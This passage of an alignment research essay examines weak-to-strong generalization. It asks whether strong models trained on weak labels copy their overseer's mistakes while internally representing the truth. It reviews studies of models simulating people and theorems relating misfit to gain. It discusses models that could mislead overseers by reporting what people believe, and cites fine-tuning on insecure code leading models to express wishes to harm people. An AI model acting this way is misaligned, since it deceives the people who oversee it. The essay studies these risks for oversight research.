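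In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this account to fine-tuning. They think pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give the answer it contains. For instance, models trained to write insecure code without being asked may express a wish to harm people, since a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The effect goes away when the training prompts request insecure code, because writing it then shows only that the character follows instructions.

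The same question applies to weak labels. Suppose a human overseer approves code that is tidy but broken. A familiar type of person judges code this way, and fine-tuning might make the student answer as that person would. If the supervisor is a small network instead, its mistakes may not resemble any person's. The closest match could be a competent person who is sometimes careless, and a student that learned to answer like this person would outperform its supervisor. So the persona account, in which a base model has no separate beliefs, still provides its own reason to think that small supervisors make the results look too good.

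Marks and colleagues also think that deep learning tends to reuse mechanisms it has already produced, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. This supports the claim that training will use a model of the overseer if one already exists. But training could just as well reuse an existing understanding of the task, so the tendency doesn't show that it will use the model of the overseer instead.

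One of their examples helps distinguish imitation from ignorance. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C at sea level, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may not know the boiling point of water. A student model's wrong answer has the same two possible explanations. Only the first involves a human simulator, and more honest reporting would not fix the second.

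### Knowledge that no writer states

Predicting people can require knowing things that none of them believe. Suppose some children go to the kitchen for biscuits, unaware that their father has eaten all the biscuits. The children expect to find some, but a good prediction of the next sentence is that they find an empty tin. A network could learn this separately for every kind of story, but it would be simpler to keep track of what is true and how each person's beliefs differ from it.

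When someone raised this sort of case, the person who had described truth as an average of opinions conceded that "averaged" was the wrong word. He agreed that a large enough network could work out something no human knows, if its training data contained the evidence and the discovery helped with prediction. He still held that a base model has no preferred speaker, and he doubted that facts would be easy to distinguish inside the network from things that are true only within a context, such as the rules about vampires. This weaker position is much more plausible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a direct translator would have nothing to report.

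Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, makes a similar point with lists of numbers that give the product of two primes before the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list could choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. To predict the primes, a network has to factor the product, which is far harder. Predicting text can therefore take more ability than writing it, and a network that predicted people perfectly would not be limited to what people can do. The training task also does not settle what sort of thing a network is. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander observes that people are also predictors at some level of description, since brains predict their next sensory input.

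Imitators can even beat the people they learn from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that this can happen when the network samples at low temperature, which means it strongly favours the moves it rates most probable. If players blunder in different ways, their blunders tend to cancel out and the most probable move is a good one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill denoising*, and distinguish it from *skill selection* and *skill generalization*, two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. Denoising would not stop a student from learning a mistake that nearly everyone makes, which is the kind of mistake an overseer is most likely to share.

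Joshi and colleagues found more direct evidence in the arithmetic networks. Just before a network answered, their probes could recover both the true and the false result from its internal activity, whichever agent it was imitating. The probes for the true result were more than 90% accurate even when the agent was untruthful. So the network computed the true answer even while predicting an agent that would get it wrong, and then selected between the two answers. These were tiny networks whose data contained many examples of both answers, so it doesn't follow that a language model would do this for a question that no human can answer. But the result does show that a model could contain only simulated people and still represent the truth separately.

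Reinforcement learning adds knowledge from another source. If a computer can check a result, for instance by running a program against tests, developers can reward correct results without asking anyone to judge them. Networks that began with random parameters have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go this way, without imitating human games. It is less clear how much language models learn from it. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier training of this kind to leave more room for abilities that do not come from personas, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew a lot.

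The persona account therefore fits the weak-to-strong experiments better than it fits the systems they are meant to represent. The students in those experiments were base models, whereas a superhuman system would probably have learned a good deal from checking its work against the world and could report things that no simulated person knows.

### What each view predicts

The clearest test would have people and a small model label the same questions, with equally many mistakes, and then train copies of one student on each set of labels. The argument that students will copy human overseers and the two views against it imply different results:

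| Supervisor and questions | Students copy people more readily | The task is easier to learn | There are only simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label questions that experts can answer | Little improvement on the supervisor | Large improvement | Up to expert level if the labels resemble an expert's, little if they resemble a layperson's |
| A small model labels the same questions | More improvement than with people | About as much as with people | Improvement towards expert level, since no familiar kind of writer makes these mistakes |
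| People label questions that no person can answer reliably | Human-level answers, although the network has worked out better ones | Answers better than any person's | Human-level answers, because the network has no better ones |
| A small model labels those same questions | Possibly better than any person's | Better than any person's | Human-level answers at best |

Nearly all the language experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" belong in the second row, where all three views imply that the student will beat its supervisor, so their success is weak evidence for any of them. Comparing the first two rows would test optimism about generalization, because an optimist has no reason to expect a student to do much worse with a human supervisor than with an equally accurate small model.

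Copying would be harder to separate from a lack of better knowledge, since both lead to human-level answers on questions that people cannot answer. Researchers would need questions of this kind whose answers a computer can check. They could then train another copy of the student on correct answers. If the copy did far better than any person while the student trained on human labels did not, the knowledge was probably already in the model and the human labels failed to bring it out. But training on correct answers might also have taught the copy something new, so the researchers would have to use few examples or look for the answers inside the original network.

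If fine-tuning selects a character, as the persona view holds, the result should also depend on who appears to be answering. Researchers could give two students identical labels, but tell one of them in its training prompts that the answers come from a layperson who is often misled by appearances. When both are later asked for an expert's answer, the student that was told this should repeat fewer of the layperson's mistakes.

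## How well models predict people, and how well they predict small networks

The argument that small supervisors inflate weak-to-strong results depends on the assumption that a pretrained model is better prepared to predict people than to predict a small network. Researchers have studied both abilities, mostly for other reasons. Social scientists want to know whether language models can stand in for human participants, and machine-learning researchers want to know whether one network can learn to reproduce another. Their results give this assumption some support, but models predict groups of people much better than they predict individuals.

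### Predicting the average answer

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models predict the answers that groups of people give. It combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions on political opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, gambles and factual problems, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model had to predict what share of people chose each option. A prediction scores 100 if it matches the real shares exactly, and 0 if it is no closer than an even split across the options. For example, if 80% of people choose the first of two options, an even split is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 18, which is 40% less, so it scores 40.

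The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than guessing an even split. The newest models in the comparison date from spring 2025, so current ones may well do better. Within each model family, scores rose with size. Among eight models, they also correlated closely with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge. These trends fit Burns and colleagues' expectation that future models will be very good at predicting people, although each doubling in size added only about as many points as the last.

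Scores also depended heavily on the type of question. The leading models did best on opinions and self-descriptions and worse on choices between gambles. On belief in conspiracy theories, they often did worse than simply predicting an even split. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant makes it worse at simulating people with unusual or objectionable views.

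The students in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments were base models, which have had no such training. On questions that divide people, base models predicted the answers better than the assistants made from them. Across all questions they did worse, and the best base model scored only 15.9. This is probably partly because they had trouble following the instructions in the prompt, so their scores may understate what they have learned about people.

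### Predicting one person's mistakes

A model can predict averages well and still be unable to copy an overseer. Suppose the overseer gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, everyone gets 50 of the questions right, and 40% of people get each of the other 50 wrong. A student that has learned these rates can predict the labels better than one that assigns a 20% chance of error to every question, because its uncertainty is 0.49 bits per label instead of 0.72. But the correct answer is still the more likely label on every question, so a student that always gives the overseer's more likely answer will copy none of the mistakes.

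A student that knows only how the average person answers can reproduce an overseer's mistakes only on questions that most people get wrong. To copy the overseer's other mistakes, it has to know something about that overseer. When developers pool labels from many raters, each rater's unusual mistakes matter less and common mistakes matter more, so average opinion predicts the pooled labels better than it predicts one rater's labels.

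Models are less accurate about narrower groups. Hu and colleagues asked five leading models about people of a particular age, income or religion, using questions chosen because such groups differ on them. All five models did worse than they had on the general population, and the drop was largest for groups defined by how often they practise their religion.

Detailed information about an individual helps surprisingly little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. In 19 new studies, they then asked the people and their twins the same questions and compared the answers on 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person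 answered 5 scores 0.83.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers made the twins' predictions better at distinguishing between people, as measured by correlation, but hardly brought them closer to what each person said. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. The twins did better than their average on knowledge and reasoning questions, which are closer to an overseer's work than most of the attitude questions in these studies.

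An overseer may also make mistakes because a bad argument is persuasive. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulations by six language models with the responses of 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics and then reconsidered their views. None of the models could predict people's initial views from their demographics and personality. When given the real initial views, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in predicting people's final views. But all six failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

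*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions from school and college tests to compare how often students picked each wrong option with the probability that language models gave it. When the models chose between lettered options, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37. The models had learned something about which wrong answers tempt the average student, without any training on the students' answers, but this knowledge was far from complete.

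### Training a model on people's choices

Most of these tests only prompt a model, whereas weak-to-strong students train on their supervisor's answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human choices in *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. In one common type, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

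On those participants, the fine-tuned model, Centaur, typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64% (converted from an average log-likelihood). Llama without the fine-tuning gave it 56%, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments gave it 57%. Pretraining alone made Llama almost as good as the psychologists' models at predicting these choices, and fine-tuning made it clearly better than them. Centaur also did well when experimenters changed the story around a task or added a third slot machine.

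Critics dispute what Centaur learned. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu) found that Centaur outperforms the psychologists' models even without a description of the task, but does worse than those models on other tasks when the person's earlier choices are removed. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always choose option J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people very badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks, though less well than with the real instructions. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and Centaur can apparently exploit such habits without understanding the task. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that simple changes to an experiment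 make Centaur behave in ways that no person would.

This criticism matters for whether a student could copy an overseer. Centaur reads a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. A weak-to-strong student normally answers each question separately, without a record of the overseer's recent answers, so knowing about streaks and habits would help it little. Centaur's skill also seems fairly specific to laboratory tasks. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, about half the score of the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model, and Peng and colleagues got worse digital twins from it than from GPT.

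Centaur's training data never followed one person from task to task, so it couldn't learn what someone's behaviour in one task implies about their behaviour in another. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) had 591 people each complete several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. This model slightly outperformed Centaur. With information from a different kind of task, the typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice rose from 44% to 46% for slot-machine tasks, and from 30% to 31% for tasks about fairness and cooperation. The improvement depended on giving the model the right person's history, so individual habits carry over between tasks to some extent. An ordinary pretrained Qwen model, a fifth of Centaur's size, beat Centaur in three of the four categories of task.

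### Simulated people who are too rational

When models simulate people inaccurately, the simulated people are often too competent. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) calls this *hyper-accuracy distortion* and reports it in a simulated "wisdom of crowds" experiment, which relies on variation in many people's guesses.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 9,831 choices between gambles. A simple standard of rationality is to take the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability). People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with the real choices at only 0.61. Its predictions came closer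 to the human choices when the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead.

Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices followed the rule less closely than the choices themselves did, and were also less accurate. The student models in Burns and colleagues' language tasks also answered without written reasoning, so we cannot assume that they would overestimate their overseers' rationality in the same way.

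Newer models have not clearly fixed the problem. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models' judgments of games with people's judgments and with the mathematically best answers. Reasoning models matched people better than earlier models did, but from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 the match with people got worse while the match with the best answers kept improving. This makes sense if people judge games fairly well but imperfectly, because a model that gets better at reasoning would then match people more closely at first, and less closely once its judgments were better than theirs.

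*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that extended reasoning did not make GPT-5 better at simulating how people handle security and privacy, and that the small GPT-4.1 Nano did better than the full GPT-4.1. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models playing students with a particular misconception gave it up at almost any sign that their answer was wrong, even when the feedback was unrelated to the misconception. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, though, and the newest ones may behave differently.

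A student that copied its overseer this imperfectly would still be more accurate than the overseer. In the 100-question example, suppose the student reproduces 10 of the overseer's 20 mistakes and answers everything else correctly. It gets 90 questions right, for a PGR of two-thirds.

However, a model that fails to act like a person when asked may still have the knowledge to do so. Developers train assistants to give correct answers, and a prompt may not easily override that training. Training on an overseer's labels would reward the student for reproducing the overseer's mistakes. Centaur shows that training on human choices can make a model much better at predicting them.

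Some of this knowledge may also be shallow. Peng and colleagues tested twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known version of the experiment and none in a new one, probably because their training data included descriptions of the well-known version. If a model's knowledge of human error comes mostly from such descriptions, it may predict famous misconceptions well but be much worse at predicting an overseer's mistakes on unfamiliar work.

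### How far students copied their small supervisors

The fall in accuracy partway through training shows that Burns and colleagues' students learned to predict their supervisors to some extent. The students had not yet seen any example twice, and they got worse on new questions, so they must have learned patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorized labels. When the student and supervisor were similar in size, accuracy usually kept rising until the end of training.

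On the language tasks, the researchers also tried stopping each run when the student agreed most with the weak labels, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. This raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with the 15 they could have gained by stopping when the student was most accurate.

They also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. A student that got everything right would agree exactly as often as its supervisor was right. The actual students often agreed noticeably more than that, on all three kinds of task. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 75, they must share at least 15 mistakes.

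But a student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so a student that finds the question hard may choose that answer on its own. A better measure of copying would subtract the mistakes that the same model shares with the supervisor when trained on correct answers instead. This problem affects chess less because a position allows many wrong moves, although two models might still choose the same bad move independently.

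It also complicates the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes. This trend surprised Burns and colleagues, since the larger students had more capacity and trained on the same labels. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when data are limited. But on a two-option question, agreeing with the supervisor's mistake means getting the question wrong. Larger models know more of the answers, so they might share fewer mistakes even if they could predict the supervisor perfectly.

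The trend is therefore good evidence that larger students copied less, but weaker evidence that they were less *able* to copy, which the argument about imitation saliency depends on. To measure ability, researchers could show students of different sizes each question with its correct answer, and train them to predict whether the supervisor got the question wrong. A larger student's better knowledge of the subject would then not lead it to disagree with the supervisor.

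### Networks that learn from other networks

Research on *knowledge distillation* has tested more directly how well one network can reproduce another. In distillation, developers train a student network on a teacher network's outputs, often to get a smaller version of a good model. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that students often make very different predictions from their teachers, even when the students have enough capacity to match them perfectly.

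In one of their tests, the student and teacher were image classifiers of identical design. As the researchers added synthetic images to the training set, the student agreed with the teacher more often, but its accuracy on test images fell. The student had been outperforming the teacher partly because it had failed to copy the teacher fully. This is much like weak-to-strong generalization between networks of equal size, and it supports Burns and colleagues' point that a student trained on unlimited weak labels should eventually imitate its teacher.

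*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students did not fully agree with teachers of the same design, regardless of the amount of data. However, its students trained on small datasets gained more from distillation when they matched their teachers better. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found little relation in language models between how closely students matched their teachers' responses and how well they performed.

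Networks are hard to copy exactly, but people may be harder because they do not always repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which digital twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers on a second occasion. People were therefore only about 82% consistent with themselves, so no number of labels would let a student predict them perfectly. With enough labels, a student could in principle learn to predict a small network perfectly, because a network with fixed parameters can give the same answer every time.

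Pretraining on human text can give a student a head start in predicting people. This advantage should shrink as the student trains on more labels, and with enough labels the small network might become easier to predict than people are. Fine-tuning usually uses few enough labels for the head start to matter.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained other models to predict that same behaviour from examples. Every model they tested predicted itself better than the others predicted it. The examples evidently left out something useful about the first model. A weak-to-strong student is in much the same position as the other models when it learns from its supervisor's labels. But the experiment did not test how well the models predict humans.

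### Mistakes that people and small models share

What a model has learned about people may also help it predict a small network, because the small network learned from people too. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk gave their test questions to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the same size as the supervisor EleutherAI used. It got 1,781 of the 3,202 questions wrong. On 52% of those, it picked the wrong answer students chose most often, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. The figure for larger models was as high as 59%.

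*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports something similar for everyday reasoning. Changing a single word in a problem about cause and effect could make people and language models fail in similar ways, and the errors were very consistent across language models. A strong student might therefore predict some of its supervisor's mistakes by expecting errors where people or language models generally make them.

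This weakens the claim that student models have learned almost nothing about how small models behave. It also weakens the persona argument that a small model's mistakes would look like a careless expert's, since many may look like an ordinary human student's. How much this matters probably depends on the task. In biology, a small model may choose the same tempting wrong answer as a person. When it classifies film reviews, its mistakes may come from odd associations with particular words and be unlike a person's.

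### Text written by earlier models

Chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, and corpora collected since then contain a growing amount of text that language models wrote. A network that trains on this text has to predict both what people write and what chatbots write, including chatbots' typical errors. Newer students may therefore begin fine-tuning with a model of some AI systems as well as a model of people, which would make the two kinds of supervisor more alike.

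The effect should be largest when the supervisor resembles the systems that wrote the text. If researchers used a popular older chatbot to label their data, a newer student might have seen many of that chatbot's answers. But a typical weak supervisor is a small classifier, and hardly any of its output reaches the internet. Its one-word labels also have almost no style to recognize, so knowing a chatbot's style, such as its politeness or frequent use of lists, would help little in predicting which film reviews the classifier gets wrong.

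Some knowledge of chatbots' errors could still carry over, because language models make many of the same errors. A student trained on thousands of chatbot attempts at reasoning problems may have learned which problems language models tend to get wrong. Its training data may also have included research papers that describe how small classifiers fail.

Researchers could look for this effect by comparing base models of similar ability from before and after 2022. They would show each model the same number of an older chatbot's answers and test how well it predicts the chatbot's mistakes on other questions. If the newer base models do better, experiments with recent students are a somewhat closer match to human supervision than Burns and colleagues' were. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with a small fine-tuned classifier, the usual kind of weak supervisor, because newer models might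 be better at predicting chatbots but not classifiers.

### Comparing both abilities on the same questions

None of these studies measures how well one model predicts both people and small networks on the same questions. The closest is Binz and colleagues' test of Centaur, which used an earlier experiment in which participants predicted moves in four economic games. Some moves came from people and others from an artificial agent with matching statistics. When simulating a participant, Centaur predicted the people's moves with 64% accuracy and the agent's with 35%.

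This result appears to show the inequality the argument needs, but Centaur may have reproduced the human participants' difficulty with the agent without sharing their limitations. The participants had shown the same pattern, and Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to choose as people do. The agent was also not a small language model.

A direct comparison would start with a set of questions that both people and small networks have answered. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk's questions would work if researchers could get individual students' answers, not only the totals. The researchers would choose people and networks that make the same number of mistakes. They would then fine-tune each copy of a large base model on 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 answers from a single labeller, either a person or a network, and test how well it predicts that labeller's mistakes on new questions. The model should be given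 the correct answer to every question, so that the test measures only what it has learned about the labeller.

A suitable score is how many fewer bits the model needs per label than a baseline that uses only that labeller's error rate. The researchers should also compare the model with a baseline that uses the difficulty of each question, because otherwise a model could score well on both people and small networks merely by recognizing questions that are hard for everybody. They should also ask people some of the questions twice, because a person's consistency limits how well anyone could predict their answers.

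The score with no answers to learn from would measure what pretraining alone provides. If the argument is right, people should already be much easier to predict than networks. The scores with more answers would show how long that advantage lasts. If it is gone after 1,000 answers, then whether the labels came from a person or a small model would make little difference to imitation in an experiment with several thousand weak labels. The researchers could also repeat the test with labels pooled from many people. Pooled labels are closer to what developers use to train a reward model, and they may be easier for a network to predict than any one person's.

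## Why an easily copied supervisor leaves less to gain, in theory

A student's ability to predict people matters for weak-to-strong generalization only if students that can copy their supervisors more easily also improve on them less. Since 2024, researchers have proved several results relevant to this. The students in their proofs are far simpler than language models, and many have just one layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed features. This lets the researchers work out exactly which of a supervisor's errors a student will pick up.

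### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered tasks in which the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measured error as the average squared difference from the true answer. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's. They proved that

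$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Training minimizes squared loss, and the student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor over all questions, as if it had unlimited labels.
- The functions the student can choose from form a *convex set*, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if developers keep the pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer.
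- The set contains the true function.

The proof is geometric. Think of every function as a point, with the average squared difference as the squared distance between two points. Call the truth $T$, the supervisor $W$ and the trained student $S$. Training picks the point in the student's set that is closest to $W$, which is called the projection of $W$ onto the set. Expanding the supervisor's error gives

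$$E[(W-T)^2] = E[(W-S)^2] + E[(S-T)^2] + 2E[(W-S)(S-T)],$$

where $E$ is the average over all questions. The first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error, so it remains to show that the last term is not negative. Take a short step from $S$ towards $T$, to the point $S+t(T-S)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. This point is a weighted average of $S$ and $T$, so it is in the set and cannot be closer to $W$ than $S$ is. Writing out that condition, cancelling the misfit from both sides and dividing by $t$ leaves

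$$2E[(W-S)(S-T)] + t\,E[(S-T)^2] \ge 0.$$

This holds however small $t$ is, so the first term cannot be negative.

If the student's set contains the supervisor $W$ as well as the truth, the closest point to $W$ is $W$ itself. The student then copies the supervisor perfectly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. A human simulator that reproduced its overseer exactly would also gain nothing, even though it could also represent the truth.

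Misfit is not good in itself, since a student that answers at random also disagrees with its supervisor often. The theorem covers only the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as well as it can. When Charikar and his co-authors swapped the two models, making the one with better representations the supervisor, more misfit came with a larger loss of accuracy.

### Where the theorem applies

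In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, students trained by small supervisors improved on them by close to the misfit. But on one dataset, the student's error was larger than the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all eight supervisors (1.07 against 0.90 for the largest). Charikar and colleagues allow for this in a second theorem, which adds terms for a student that can only come close to the truth and for a limited number of labels. Halving the terms for limited labels takes 16 times as many labels.

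Neither theorem covers most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues, who mainly used classification tasks and trained the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, but with an unusual training objective. It penalizes the student for giving a high probability to answers the supervisor considers unlikely, whereas ordinary training penalizes it for giving a low probability to answers the supervisor considers likely. For non-convex sets, they average the predictions of many trained students, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of students grows.

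*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves its inequality without assuming that the set is convex or contains the truth. The inequality holds on average over many training runs and has an extra term that disappears when the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it. As in the chess example, averaging removes mistakes specific to one supervisor, but not those that nearly all supervisors share.

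The clearest result for this question is an exact formula in Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. For a student that projects the labels onto what it can represent, they split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second, so

$$\text{gain} = \text{error the student cannot represent} - \text{student's error with correct labels}.$$

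If the student can represent the truth, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. A student could therefore gain very different amounts from a person and a small model that are equally accurate.

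An overseer without correct answers may not be able to tell whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai describe a case where the supervisor's labels, and the student trained on them, are identical under two possible sets of correct answers. The student is worse than the supervisor under one set and better under the other. The misfit between student and supervisor is the same under both, and no amount of unlabelled data could show which set is correct.

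### Errors that are possible but hard to copy

In these results, a student either can or cannot represent an error. But a large network can represent almost anything, including a small model's answers, so how easily it learns them in training matters more. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model, models this ease of learning with a penalty on large weights. The following example is invented.

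A supervisor's label is the truth plus an error $z$, which is unrelated to the truth and has an average square of 1. The student represents the truth so strongly that the penalty hardly affects it. It also has a feature with the value $sz$, which tracks the supervisor's error. The scale $s$ is how strongly the pretrained network represents that error. To copy the error completely, the student would have to give the feature a weight of $1/s$, which is large if $s$ is small. With a penalty of 1, it chooses the weight $w$ that minimizes

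$$(1-ws)^2 + w^2,$$

where the first term is the misfit and the second is the penalty. The best weight is $w = s/(s^2+1)$, so the student copies a fraction $ws = s^2/(s^2+1)$ of the error.

| Scale of the error feature, $s$ | Share of the error copied | Misfit | Student's error (the supervisor's is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

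All three students could copy the supervisor perfectly if the penalty were zero. They differ only in how strongly they represented its errors beforehand, so $s$ could serve as the precise definition of salience that Burns and colleagues did not give.

Here the misfit is an average, so the number of labels makes no difference. If the misfit is instead a sum over $n$ labels and the penalty stays at 1, the student copies a fraction $ns^2/(ns^2+1)$ of the error. At a scale of $s = 0.1$, copying half of the error takes 100 labels and copying 99% takes about 10,000. At $s = 10$, one label is enough for 99%.

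The truth can also be hard for the student to learn. If, in the averaged version, the feature for the truth has a scale of 0.1, the feature for the error has a scale of 10, and the truth also has an average square of 1, the student learns 1% of the truth and 99% of the error. Its own error is then about 1.96, nearly twice the supervisor's. A superhuman model might be in this position on questions where its pretraining data contain many opinions but no answers. The students in the language experiments were probably in the opposite position, since pretraining leakage would have made the truth easy to learn and their small supervisors' errors may have been hard to learn.

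Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) proved a general version for representations with many features in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If a pattern in the labels has strength $\lambda$ in the student's representations, the student learns a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$ of it, where $\beta$ stands for the penalty and anything else that favours small weights. The invented example is the case $\lambda = s^2$ and $\beta = 1$.

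Their analysis also separates copying the training labels from copying the supervisor's mistakes on new questions. In a toy example, the supervisor's error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from understating the true signal and 0.24 from unrelated noise. The student has a clean feature for the truth, plus a very large number of weak random features that let it memorize the noise in its training labels almost perfectly. The memorized noise does not affect its answers to new questions, so its error there is only 0.16. If the student also had a strong feature that tracked the noise, it would repeat the noise on new questions, and its error would return to 0.4. A model of the overseer could be a feature of this kind.

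Xue and colleagues tested the theory on five language tasks with 52 language models, and on molecules with 150 small transformers. They measured how much the student's strong patterns overlapped with what the supervisor's representations lacked. Student errors tended to be larger when the overlap was greater, even when they fine-tuned all of a seven-billion-parameter model. This is fairly good evidence that the linear theory is relevant to real networks. But all of the supervisors were networks, so the tests do not show how strongly a student represents people's mistakes.

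The same tools could measure that directly, without any fine-tuning. Researchers would need a set of questions that people and a small model had labelled equally accurately. They could then subtract the correct answers from each set of labels and calculate what share of the remaining errors falls within the student's strong patterns. A larger share for people would mean that their mistakes are more salient to the student.

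### The cost of a simulator in bits

Salience could also be defined in bits, as in the earlier calculations, by counting the extra bits needed to specify a simulator of the supervisor, given what the network already contains. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the supervisor gets 10% of labels wrong. By the formula used earlier, a student that answers correctly and treats the mistakes as noise needs 0.469 bits per label. A simulator that matches 98% of the labels needs 0.141, saving about 0.328 bits per label.

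If the network already has a good model of the supervisor, and pointing to that model takes 50 extra bits, the simulator becomes the better explanation after about 153 labels. If the network has to learn the supervisor's habits from scratch, and this takes 10,000 extra bits, the simulator becomes the better explanation only after about 30,500 labels. A fine-tuning run with 5,000 labels would therefore produce a simulator in the first case and a student that answers correctly in the second, although both supervisors are right 90% of the time.

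The simulator also has to be accurate, and the evidence on digital twins suggests that models predict individuals rather poorly. A 50-bit simulator that matches 91% of the labels saves about 0.033 bits per label compared with the truth, so it needs about 1,500 labels to make up for its 50 bits. That is still well within an ordinary fine-tuning run, but a slightly worse simulator that matched fewer than 90% would never make up for them, because it would fit the labels less well than the truth does.

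The two measures can disagree. The ridge measure is closer to how gradient descent works, at least when fine-tuning barely changes the network's features, and the measure in bits is closer to Christiano's original argument.

### A student without the right hypothesis

If a large network can represent whatever a small one can, enough of the small model's labels should lead it to the hypothesis "answer as the small model does". In autumn 2025, an alignment researcher proposed a Bayesian explanation of why students still outperform their supervisors, which is that the student does not have this hypothesis.

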